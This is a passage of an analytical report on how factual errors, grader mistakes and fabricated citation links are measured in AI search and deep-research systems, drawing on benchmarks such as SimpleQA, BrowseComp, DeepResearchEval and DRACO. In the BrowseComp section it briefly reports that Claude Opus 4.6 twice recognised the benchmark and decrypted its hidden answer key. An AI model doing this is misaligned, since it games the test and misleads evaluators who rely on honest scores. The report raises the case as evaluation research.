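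Making a model more willing to abstain can reduce factual errors much more than longer reasoning does. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it left about half the questions unanswered. Per hundred questions, it gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Most people would prefer that result, although users who needed the missing answers would still have to find them elsewhere.

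Reasoning could matter more when a model has search results to work with, but tests without search can't measure this. Reasoning might help the model choose a better query, rule out a page about a different person with the same name, or weigh two sources that disagree.

### When more research makes a good answer worse

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combines Deep Research's multi-step research with a visual browser and tools for running code. In OpenAI's comparison, it did worse than o3 with browsing on both tests.

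| Test | ChatGPT agent, right | ChatGPT agent, wrong | o3 with browsing, right | o3 with browsing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 94.3% | 4.3% | 96.6% | 2.4% |
| SimpleQA | 91.4% | 7.9% | 95.4% | 4.6% |

On SimpleQA, the gap of 3.3 percentage points amounts to about 140 questions, too many to be due to chance. OpenAI explains the gap by saying that the agent's more thorough research exposed flaws in the answer key. For instance, the key may have relied on a Wikipedia page that was wrong. If the agent found the correct answer and o3 repeated Wikipedia's mistake, the grader would have marked the agent wrong and o3 right.

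This explanation is more plausible than it first appears. Suppose that on a share $x$ of questions the answer key is wrong, the agent gives the true answer, and o3 gives the answer in the key. The agent's true error rate is then $7.9\% - x$, and o3's is $4.6\% + x$. The two are equal when $x$ is 1.65%, or about 70 questions. Correcting the key on one of these questions removes an error from the agent and adds one to o3, which narrows the gap by two errors.

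Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, which would be around 130 questions. That is probably enough for OpenAI's explanation to hold, but only if the agent answered more than half of those questions correctly while o3 gave the wrong answer in the key. Such a large difference seems unlikely between two models from the same family. OpenAI mentions a manual investigation but doesn't report how many cases it found, which would settle the matter.

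OpenAI offers this explanation only for SimpleQA. On PersonQA, the agent had nearly twice o3's error rate. Outdated answers in the answer key could have hurt the agent there too, as they had hurt Deep Research, but o3 was also browsing and could have found the same recent information. In a fair test, people would research every question on which the two systems disagree, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Outsiders could also run both kinds of system on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a smaller version of SimpleQA in which Google researchers corrected faulty answers and removed duplicate questions.

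Extra research can also make answers worse without any flaw in the key. Suppose a system would answer a share $p$ of questions correctly after a quick search. More research turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability $a$, and a wrong answer into a right one with probability $b$. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,b - p\,a$$

and more research helps only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

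With o3's 95.4% on SimpleQA, the right-hand side is about 21, so further research would have to be about 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If only half the initial answers were right, more research would help as long as $b$ was larger than $a$. A ratio of 21 is difficult to reach because each additional page may contain an old figure, facts about a different person with the same name, or a confidently stated mistake. The same problem may explain why the search agent in the study described earlier became less accurate when forced to continue past its chosen stopping point.

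The agent also differed from o3 in its training and tools, so its lower scores may not be due to the number of steps. But according to the formula, more research should help most on questions that a quick search usually gets wrong, and another test can check this.

### BrowseComp and questions that need many searches

BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each question's writer started from a fact and described it through a combination of clues. For example, a question might ask for a conference paper from a certain range of years whose first author went to one university and whose fourth author went to another. Finding the paper could mean going through thousands of authors, but checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes. People who tried to answer the questions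 without AI gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| o1 | 9.9% | 65% |
| Deep Research | 51.5% | 91% |

Search access alone barely helped on these questions. GPT-4o got almost all of them wrong without a browser and only slightly fewer wrong with one. Even with the browser, it did worse than o1, which had no browser but could work out a few answers by reasoning from what it had learned in training. Deep Research, which could both search and reason about what to search for next, answered about half the questions correctly. OpenAI had trained it on tasks of this kind, so its score may overstate how well it handles other difficult research.

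The prediction holds for ChatGPT agent. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, about 17 points above Deep Research, even though it had done worse than o3 with browsing on the easier questions in SimpleQA and PersonQA. This still compares products with different models, but Wei, Sun and colleagues also varied how much computation Deep Research could use on each BrowseComp question, and its accuracy rose steadily as the amount increased. That is the closest thing to a direct test of search budget with the model held fixed.

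They also ran Deep Research up to 64 times on each question and selected one of its answers. Picking the most common answer helped, and picking the answer for which the system stated the highest confidence helped more. The selection methods they tried improved accuracy by 15% to 25% over a single attempt. Because the extra computation goes to independent attempts instead of one longer attempt, an early mistake in one can't spread to the others.

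### Confidence after searching

Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them will be right. Poor calibration can harm readers as much as a high error rate, because it removes the warning that would have prompted them to check an answer.

GPT-4o got almost every BrowseComp question wrong, so its calibration error is close to its average stated confidence. That confidence must have been about 70% without browsing and about 84% with it. Browsing gave the model roughly one more right answer per hundred questions, but also made it considerably more confident in the 98 it still got wrong. Wei, Sun and colleagues suggest that access to web tools may increase a model's confidence in incorrect answers. A model can easily become more confident after opening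 many pages, even if those pages don't support its answer.

Deep Research's 91% calibration error is harder to explain. A system that was right 51.5% of the time and claimed to be certain every time would have a calibration error of 48.5% on the usual definition. To reach 91%, it would have to be very confident when wrong and very doubtful when right. Choosing its most confident answer would then have made the results worse, but in the experiment with repeated attempts this worked better than the alternatives. The 91% probably comes from a different formula or from a problem in how OpenAI collected the confidence scores, so it doesn't prove that Deep Research is wildly overconfident. The experiment is more informative because it shows that the system's confidence helped to identify its better answers, even if the percentages were unreliable.

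BrowseComp scores have risen quickly since then, and the best systems now outperform people given two hours on these questions. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 89.3% for the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the newly launched model as the state of the art in browsing.

Higher scores also make contamination more important. Anthropic reported in 2026 that in two cases its Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. Two questions out of 1,266 hardly change a score, but finding them required reading the model's trajectories. An accuracy of 89% also doesn't show how many of the remaining 11% were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

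### From answer keys to flagged conversations

OpenAI now tests hallucination with the user-flagged conversations described earlier instead of PersonQA and SimpleQA. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card use this newer test. It also appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

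Moving on from the older tests makes sense. With browsing, o3 already disagreed with SimpleQA's answer key on only 4.6% of questions, and about 3% of the key is probably wrong. A better system therefore has little room to improve its score and may even lose points for correct answers. Flagged conversations are also much closer to what people ask. However, without the older tests, the o3 comparison can't be extended to the newest models using these sections alone.

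The trend is still encouraging. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer of the flagged ones. Neither hallucination section states whether the models could search. The improvement could come from better memory, better use of search, or more willingness to abstain, and a buyer choosing between ordinary chat and deep research would want to know which.

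OpenAI also reran recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and used a model to label problems in the new responses. This has the advantage of using ordinary conversations instead of known failures. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also mentions some increases, apparently in fabricated facts, but considers them low-risk because such facts were very rare and the labeling model was not very precise.

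Newer models don't always make fewer factual errors. According to Aigazine, a technology site summarizing OpenAI's results on ChatGPT-style prompts, 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Search was probably on, because Aigazine reports errors in 8.8% of GPT-5.1 responses, the same figure OpenAI gives for that model with search.

GPT-6.2 may be another exception. Within hours of its release on November 17, 2026, developers were complaining of unstable behavior, poor communication and more hallucination, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). First-day complaints come from people who noticed a problem and posted about it, so they can't be compared with an error rate. They are a good reason to rerun one's own test questions after a model update, using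 the same search settings both times.

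## Checking a long report claim by claim

A twenty-page market study has no answer key, so to estimate how much of it is false, a grader has to pick out the claims and check each one against outside evidence. Language models now do most of this grading, and how they select and check claims can change the reported error rate by more than the differences between the systems being tested.

### From a report to an error rate

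Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, use a typical version of the procedure:

1. A model splits the report into passages and picks out the statements in each. Ideally, every statement is an atomic claim, meaning that it asserts a single thing.
2. The model drops anything that nobody could check, such as advice or opinion. It keeps statements about numbers, events, dates, places and people.
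3. An agent searches the web for evidence on each remaining statement, whether or not the report gave a source.
4. The agent labels the statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. Unknown means that it found too little evidence to decide.
5. The evaluator adds up the labels. The headline score is the share of statements labeled Right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{Right}}}{N_{\text{statements}}}$$

A statement that the agent couldn't settle therefore lowers the score as much as a false one.

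Claim-by-claim checking predates deep-research systems. In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits model-written biographies into atomic facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. A year later, Google researchers built SAFE, which searches Google repeatedly for each fact and judges it from the result snippets. Both methods suit claims that one sentence on one page can settle, such as a birth date. But a claim in a research report may depend on several papers and on details that no snippet contains.

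One sentence that DeepResearchEval's grader checked was about the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It claimed that SMIC had developed 7-nanometer chips without EUV equipment (machines that print the finest chip features using extreme ultraviolet light) and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometers. Splitting the sentence and applying the grader's own reasoning to each part gives these labels:

| Atomic claim | What the grader concluded | Label |
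|---|---|---|
| SMIC has produced 7 nm chips | A 2023 Bloomberg article describes one in a Huawei phone | True |
| SMIC did so without EUV equipment | The evidence supports this | True |
| SMIC mass-produces 5 nm chips | Sources only speculate about it | Undecided |

None of the three claims is false on this evidence, but the grader didn't split the sentence into separate claims and labeled all of it Wrong. That looks like a mistake even under the grader's own instructions, which reserve Wrong for statements that are contradicted or that mix accurate and inaccurate content. If part of a statement is correct and the rest can't be verified, the label should be Unknown. The grader also cited articles from September 2023 and February 2024, while the reports date from August to November 2025, so SMIC could have started 5-nanometer production in between.

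Bundling claims together raises the error rate when a statement is counted as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. If 3% of atomic claims are wrong, independently of each other, 8.7% of statements that combine three of them are wrong.

Models differ a lot in how finely they split text into claims. In *DEER*, a benchmark of expert-level reports (Han, Kim et al., 2025), people marked an average of 7.2 claims per paragraph, while GPT-5.2 extracted up to 7.9 and GPT-5-mini as few as 5.2. In the cheaper setting that *DEER* adopted, GPT-5-mini also missed about 9% of the human-marked claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) avoids splitting errors by labeling whole sentences, but then a single doubtful detail counts against everything else in the sentence. Error rates from studies that split text differently are not comparable.

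### Nine systems, 900 reports

Wang, Wang and colleagues gave 100 tasks to each of nine commercial systems in the second half of 2025. One task asked them to compare e-scooter rules and injury trends in the United States, the European Union and China. The table shows how GPT-5-mini, using web search, labeled the statements in the reports. The shares labeled Wrong and Unknown are calculated from the average counts per report. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded quality separately.

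| Deep-research system | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Wrong statements per report | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 5.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 4.2 | 8.51 |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 1.8 | 5.25 |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 2.7 | 7.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.4% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 3.4 | 7.17 |
| Doubao | 69.5% | 9.2% | 21.3% | 7.4 | 7.06 |
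| Grok 4 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 5.4 | 6.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 6.2 | 7.53 |
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 9.1 | 6.86 |

The grader found evidence against only about 15% of Perplexity's claims, so its 58.9% score does not mean that the other 41% were false. For every system, Unknown was much more common than Wrong, and some of the Unknown claims must be true.

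Quality and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across the nine systems, with a rank correlation of about −0.08. Gemini came first on quality and second on accuracy, but Claude came second on quality and second to last on accuracy. Manus was the most accurate and had the second-lowest quality score. The quality grader had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so a high quality score is no reason to trust a report's facts.

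DeepSeek had the fewest wrong statements per report because its reports were short, averaging 25 checked statements compared with Gemini's 87. Gemini's statements were less likely to be wrong, but its reports contained more than twice as many wrong statements as DeepSeek's.

The grader also chose which claims to check, because it was instructed to focus on core claims and not verify every sentence. It checked about one statement per 220 characters in DeepSeek's reports and about one per 900 in OpenAI's. Long web addresses and passages of analysis probably explain part of this difference. But the grader may have skipped many checkable claims in the longest reports, and nobody knows whether those were as accurate as the ones it checked.

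At least one of the model names is also questionable, because DeepResearchEval dates its Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports to August 2025, a month before Anthropic released that model.

None of the nine systems is a single-pass baseline. The researchers had a model answer the candidate tasks without search, but only to remove the tasks it handled well. DeepResearchEval can therefore help a buyer choose between deep-research products, but it can't show whether any of them makes fewer errors than a model answering from memory.

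### Counting contradictions and ticking off facts

Other benchmarks have scores with "fact" in the name that don't measure whether claims are true. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 systems on 100 tasks and scored each report for "Factual & Logical Consistency". Two models check each report for places where it contradicts itself, and each contradiction lowers the score from a starting point of 100. A false figure doesn't lower the score if the report repeats it consistently.

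Long reports are at a disadvantage here because they contain more pairs of claims that could contradict each other. Ten claims form 45 pairs, while 150 claims form 11,175. The eight models with ordinary web search averaged 69.7, and the five single-agent deep-research products, several of which wrote much longer reports, averaged 62.9. Length alone could explain that gap, so it is weak evidence that deep research makes reports less consistent.

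*DRACO* (2026) uses checklists instead. Perplexity built this benchmark, and it ranks Perplexity first. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity Deep Research, which Perplexity rewrote to protect privacy and make them harder. Experts, with help from a language model, wrote about 39 criteria per task, and roughly half of them concern factual accuracy. A model grader decides whether the report meets each criterion. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, the score is

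$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}$$

limited to between 0 and 100%. Penalties have negative weights, but the factual part of an average checklist has 20.1 facts to include and only 0.4 penalties. A report therefore loses points for leaving out an expected fact, while a false statement about anything not on the list usually costs nothing.

| System | DRACO factual accuracy |
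|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 57.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% |

Perplexity took some steps that work against its own product. It sampled requests whose users had seemed unhappy with the answers, and it sent a task back for revision if Perplexity Deep Research scored above 90%. But Perplexity has presumably tuned its product on requests like these, and it wrote the prompts for the Claude models in the comparison. Someone else needs to confirm that its product ranks first. In DeepResearchEval, an earlier version of the product came last on accuracy, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

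Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, also use checklists, which are written entirely by people and include penalties for incorrect content. Even the leading products met less than 68% of the criteria on average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the unmet criteria mainly to missed context and poor reasoning about what the systems had found, so the share of unmet criteria isn't a factual error rate either.

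### The same model with and without deep research

No study seems to have counted the false claims in long reports from the same model with deep research on and off. DEER comes closest in design. In it, Han and colleagues gave 50 report-writing tasks to several models in up to four modes: fast (single-pass generation), thinking (which adds reasoning), thinking with web search, and deep research. This table shows the scores for "Information Integrity", out of 10.

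| Model | Fast | Thinking | Thinking and search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.23 | 1.14 | 5.10 | 6.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.33 | 2.27 | 6.92 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 5.57 | not tested |

Adding search to thinking raised the three models' scores by roughly 3.5 to 4.7 points, but this is weak evidence that their claims were more accurate, because DEER checks claims against the report's own sources and a model working from memory has retrieved none. If a sentence has no citation, the grader looks for an earlier sentence that the uncited one depends on and uses that sentence's source.

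The comparison between search and deep research is fairer, because both modes can cite pages. Deep research raised Qwen's score by 1.3 points and lowered Claude's by 1.0. Scores for the amount and range of evidence also rose for Qwen, from 5.45 to 7.90, and fell for Claude, from 7.62 to 5.66. Claude may have already searched well by itself and gained nothing from the added structure, but with 50 tasks and two models this is a guess.

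Search also seems to have made the reasoning worse. Claude scored 5.70 for analytical soundness when thinking without search, 5.14 with search and 5.31 with deep research. Qwen scored 5.32, 4.44 and 4.80. Han and colleagues suggest that mixing in diverse outside information can make the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

DRACO's results are more favorable to deep research. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model, Perplexity's system scored 10.0 points higher on factual accuracy than the same model with ordinary search and code tools. With Opus 4.5 the gain was 16.2 points, but length may have contributed, because Perplexity's system wrote more than twice as much as Opus 4.5 did with ordinary tools. With Opus 4.6 the two wrote almost the same amount, so length explains little of the 10-point gain.

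But the ordinary version of Opus 4.6 also did a lot of reading. It took in about 690,000 tokens per task, compared with 780,000 for Perplexity's system, and ran for over three minutes. The 10-point gap therefore reflects Perplexity's search tools, prompts and way of organizing the work, not the difference between one search and many.

With ordinary search, GPT-5 scored 68.3 for consistency on LiveResearchBench. Inside two open-source deep-research frameworks, it scored 71.3 and 69.9. These differences are small, and the score counts only contradictions. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with plain search beat the corresponding deep-research products on some long-form datasets. Those scores cover overall quality, and the products may have run on older models.

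The evidence that deep-research systems do better than ordinary search is mixed. The one clear gain in factual accuracy comes from a company testing its own product, on a measure that mostly rewards including the right facts.

### How often experts get the labels wrong

Researchers usually validate a model grader by comparing it with people, but Huang and colleagues tested the human checkers themselves. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, and asked each to propose research questions on topics where they had published as first author. Deep-research systems wrote reports on these questions, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

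A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. To make the false ones, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes such systems make, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or citing the wrong study. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Without assistance, they labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

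The specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, but 120 of the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have got 120 right, or 84%. The specialists accepted at least 33 of the false claims, if they misjudged all 23 true ones, and at most 56, if they judged every true one correctly. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. Planted errors may be harder to spot than natural ones, and the specialists had 40 claims to check in each report, some of which could take hours each. Still, any study that treats one expert's label as the truth has the same problem with errors the expert misses.

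Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure they call audit-then-score. The experts' labels and reasons form the first version of the benchmark. A model checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence. An expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the model's case is stronger. The model receives its score after these revisions. The process then repeats with the next model, starting from the revised labels.

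| Round | Model whose work the experts audited | Expert accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. Some of the improvement may come from the experts seeing the same claims again, but in the first round they didn't simply defer to the model. They accepted its correction on 32 of the 40 claims where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their verdicts on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and it was wrong. Nothing changed on the 16 claims that both had gotten wrong, and the procedure can't remove errors that the experts and every model share.

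It also risks circularity, because a model can improve its own score by persuading the auditor to accept a wrong label. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims in the final benchmark are contradicted or inconclusive. In DeepResearchEval, the share of statements not labeled Right was similar, ranging from 18% to 41%. However, Huang and colleagues chose claims that were important or risky, so the share across a whole report is probably lower.

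### What model graders miss

Model graders make mistakes in both directions. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers at Yale and IBM planted single faults in reports and had models score the original and altered versions separately. The best grader, GPT-5.3-Codex, correctly scored the original higher for 47.5% of the faults, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 35.0%.

Grading a report piece by piece worked better than grading it whole, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4's from 38.0% to 55.3%. Missing evidence and incomplete coverage were easier to notice in a short passage, while drifting off topic was easier to notice in the full report. Wang, Ming and colleagues found something similar with LiveResearchBench, where models that gave each report a single overall rating agreed with people less than 60% of the time. After judging a report favorably overall, the models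 rarely checked its details.

Graders also reject true claims. DeepResearchEval's grader checked a statement that basic AI triage systems cost hospitals $50,000 to $200,000 and found a source giving that range, but labeled the claim Unknown because the source wasn't authoritative enough. A grader that relies on its own memory can also mistake true claims about recent events for fabrications. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) includes a category for graders that make this mistake because of gaps in their knowledge.

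Human checks of these graders can give much more reassuring results. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a model's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and found the model reasonable in 97.5% of their judgments. But they saw the model's reasoning before deciding, and an explanation can be reasonable even when the grader has missed an error. Planted faults are a better test of what a grader misses.

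DeepResearchEval's human check is more informative. Four experts labeled 80 statements, and the grader's labels matched theirs 73% of the time. Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the grader on 70% of them. In one case, the experts accepted that DeepSeek trained a model using "2,788M" hours of chip time, and only the grader marked this as wrong. The correct figure was 2.788 million. If the grader and the experts were right whenever they agreed, the grader's accuracy was about 92%. That is an upper limit, because the DeepFact study shows how often experts miss errors.

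Changing the grader doesn't reliably help. *DRACO*'s three graders gave the same Perplexity reports overall scores of 50.4, 70.5 and 75.5. All three ranked the same system first, but Gemini 3 Pro ranked OpenAI's o3 product above Claude Opus 4.5 with search, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked it below. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that six grader models agreed with people to about the same degree overall. *ReportBench* (2025) collects six verdicts on each statement, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the models share.

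### What grading errors do to the reported rate

Suppose a share $p$ of a report's claims is unsupported. If a grader flags a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good claims, the reported rate is

$$r = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

Huang and colleagues ran several automatic checkers on their expert-audited claims, and their results imply rough values of $d$ and $f$ for each. The last column applies those values to a report in which 10% of the claims are unsupported.

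| Checker (all using GPT-4.1) | Unsupported claims flagged ($d$) | Good claims wrongly flagged ($f$) | Reported rate if the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 77% | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-Researcher | 22% | 1% | 3% |

The same report could appear to have an unsupported rate of 3% or 61%, depending on the checker. SAFE works from search snippets and tends to label a claim unsupported when it can't find a matching one. GPT-Researcher, a deep-research agent that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker, accepts pages that are only on the right topic. The claims in this test were unusually difficult and many of the errors were planted, so the checkers would probably do better on ordinary text.

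A poor checker also makes real differences between systems look smaller. If two systems' true rates differ by 5 percentage points, their reported rates differ by only $5(d-f)$ points. That is about 1 point with SAFE or GPT-Researcher and about 3 with DeepFact-Eval.

This calculation assumes that the checker is equally accurate on both systems' text, which is unlikely when one writes a short answer from memory and the other writes a technical report. Suppose 10% of the claims in each text are unsupported, and SAFE wrongly flags 59% of the supported claims in the report but only 10% of those in the short answer, whose claims are simpler. The measured unsupported rate would then be 61% for the report and 17% for the short answer, even though the two are equally reliable.

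## Checking the citations

An evaluator who wants to know whether a report's citations can be trusted can check them in this order:

1. Does the address resolve, meaning that it leads to a page that loads?
2. If it doesn't, did the page ever exist? An address that seems never to have existed is a fabricated link.
3. Does the page support the claim?
4. Is the page a good source?
5. Has the report left important claims uncited?

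A short program can do most of the first two checks. The others require a person or a model to read the page or the report.

Models that answer from memory do badly even on the second check. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. A system that searches should do much better, because it can copy the address of a page it has found.

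Early AI search tools often failed to identify sources that were easy to find. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight of them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. According to Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that 154 of Grok 3's citations across 200 prompts led to error pages. The Tow Center ran each query only once and tested quick search tools, so its results are weak evidence about deep research.

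### Dead links and fabricated links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ten systems of both kinds from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used answers already collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

They requested every cited address and counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, except for the "forbidden" error (code 403), which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none. This report calls hallucinated links fabricated.

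The last column of this table multiplies each system's links per question by its rate of fabricated links.

| System | Links per question | Dead | Fabricated | Fabricated links per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
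| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2 |

Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of all links from the two deep-research agents were fabricated, compared with 4.8% of all links from the eight search-augmented models. But Gemini produced 73% of the deep-research links, so the pooled rate mostly reflects Gemini's. OpenAI Deep Research had a lower fabrication rate than any of OpenAI's search-augmented models in the test, although it also ran on a different base model.

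The closest comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two modes. Deep research had an almost three times higher rate of fabricated links than the other mode (13.3% against 4.8%). It also cited seven times as many pages, so a reader would see about twenty times as many fabricated links per question. The modes may also differ in their tools and instructions, so the number of research steps isn't necessarily the cause.

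Rao and colleagues suggest that a system writing a long synthesis may combine patterns from several real web addresses into a plausible new one. They also suggest that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea because neither company discloses enough about how its system works.

The paper reports an extremely small probability that the pooled difference is due to chance. But the test treats every link as independent, and a hundred links from one report are not independent. The abstract also gives 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the counts for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes other systems in the collection.

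### When a real page looks fabricated

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds. However, if a real page disappears before the archive saves a copy, their method counts its address as fabricated, which makes the rates too high.

The archive has long had gaps. *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) found that the archive held 79% to 98% of the addresses, depending on the sample. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012) mentions a delay of 6 to 24 months before a saved page became visible to users. The delay may be shorter now, but recent pages are still the most likely to be missing, and research reports cite many recent pages.

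We can estimate the size of the problem from a newer study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which collected 171,264 real conversations from 613 users of four chatbots. The study applied a similar archive test to the cited links, but only to those that returned a clear "not found" or "gone" error. Of the links that ChatGPT's own search engine had returned, the test flagged 2.0% as hallucinated. The model can't have invented these addresses, because the search engine gave them to it. Most were probably real pages that disappeared without being archived, although a search index may contain some faulty addresses.

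In that group, 5,756 links led to missing pages, and the archive had copies of 2,566 of them, or 45%. This suggests a correction to Rao and colleagues' figures. Let $H$ be the share of links that are dead with no archived copy, $S$ the share that are dead with a copy, and $c$ the chance that the archive saved a page before it vanished. The share that are truly fabricated is then

$$F = H - S\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

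| System | Reported rate | If the archive saved 79% of vanished pages | If it saved 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 13.3% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0% |

The formula gives a negative number for OpenAI in the last column, so archive gaps alone could explain all of its apparent fabrications. Gemini Deep Research would still have about twice the fabrication rate of the same model with ordinary search. These are rough estimates, because chatbot users and research benchmarks don't produce the same mix of links.

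Besides the false alarms caused by the archive, Rao and colleagues' main test produced others by counting a link as dead if the site timed out or returned a "too many requests" error. In another part of the study, they opened a sample of such links in a real browser. Nearly all the "too many requests" links and about half of the connection failures were live, or at least on a working site.

Other errors make the rate too low. In the same browser check, 99.7% of the "forbidden" links were "not dead", but most led to a paywall or a page blocking robots. Such a page shows that the publisher's site is running, but it doesn't confirm that the cited article exists, since a made-up article number might produce the same blocking page. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates aren't reliable lower bounds.

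OpenAI's four search-augmented models cited about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues think this suggests that the models wrote addresses without relying on search results. Alternatively, something could have altered real addresses, for instance by adding a tracking tag, and caused the archive lookup to fail.

### Links from newer models

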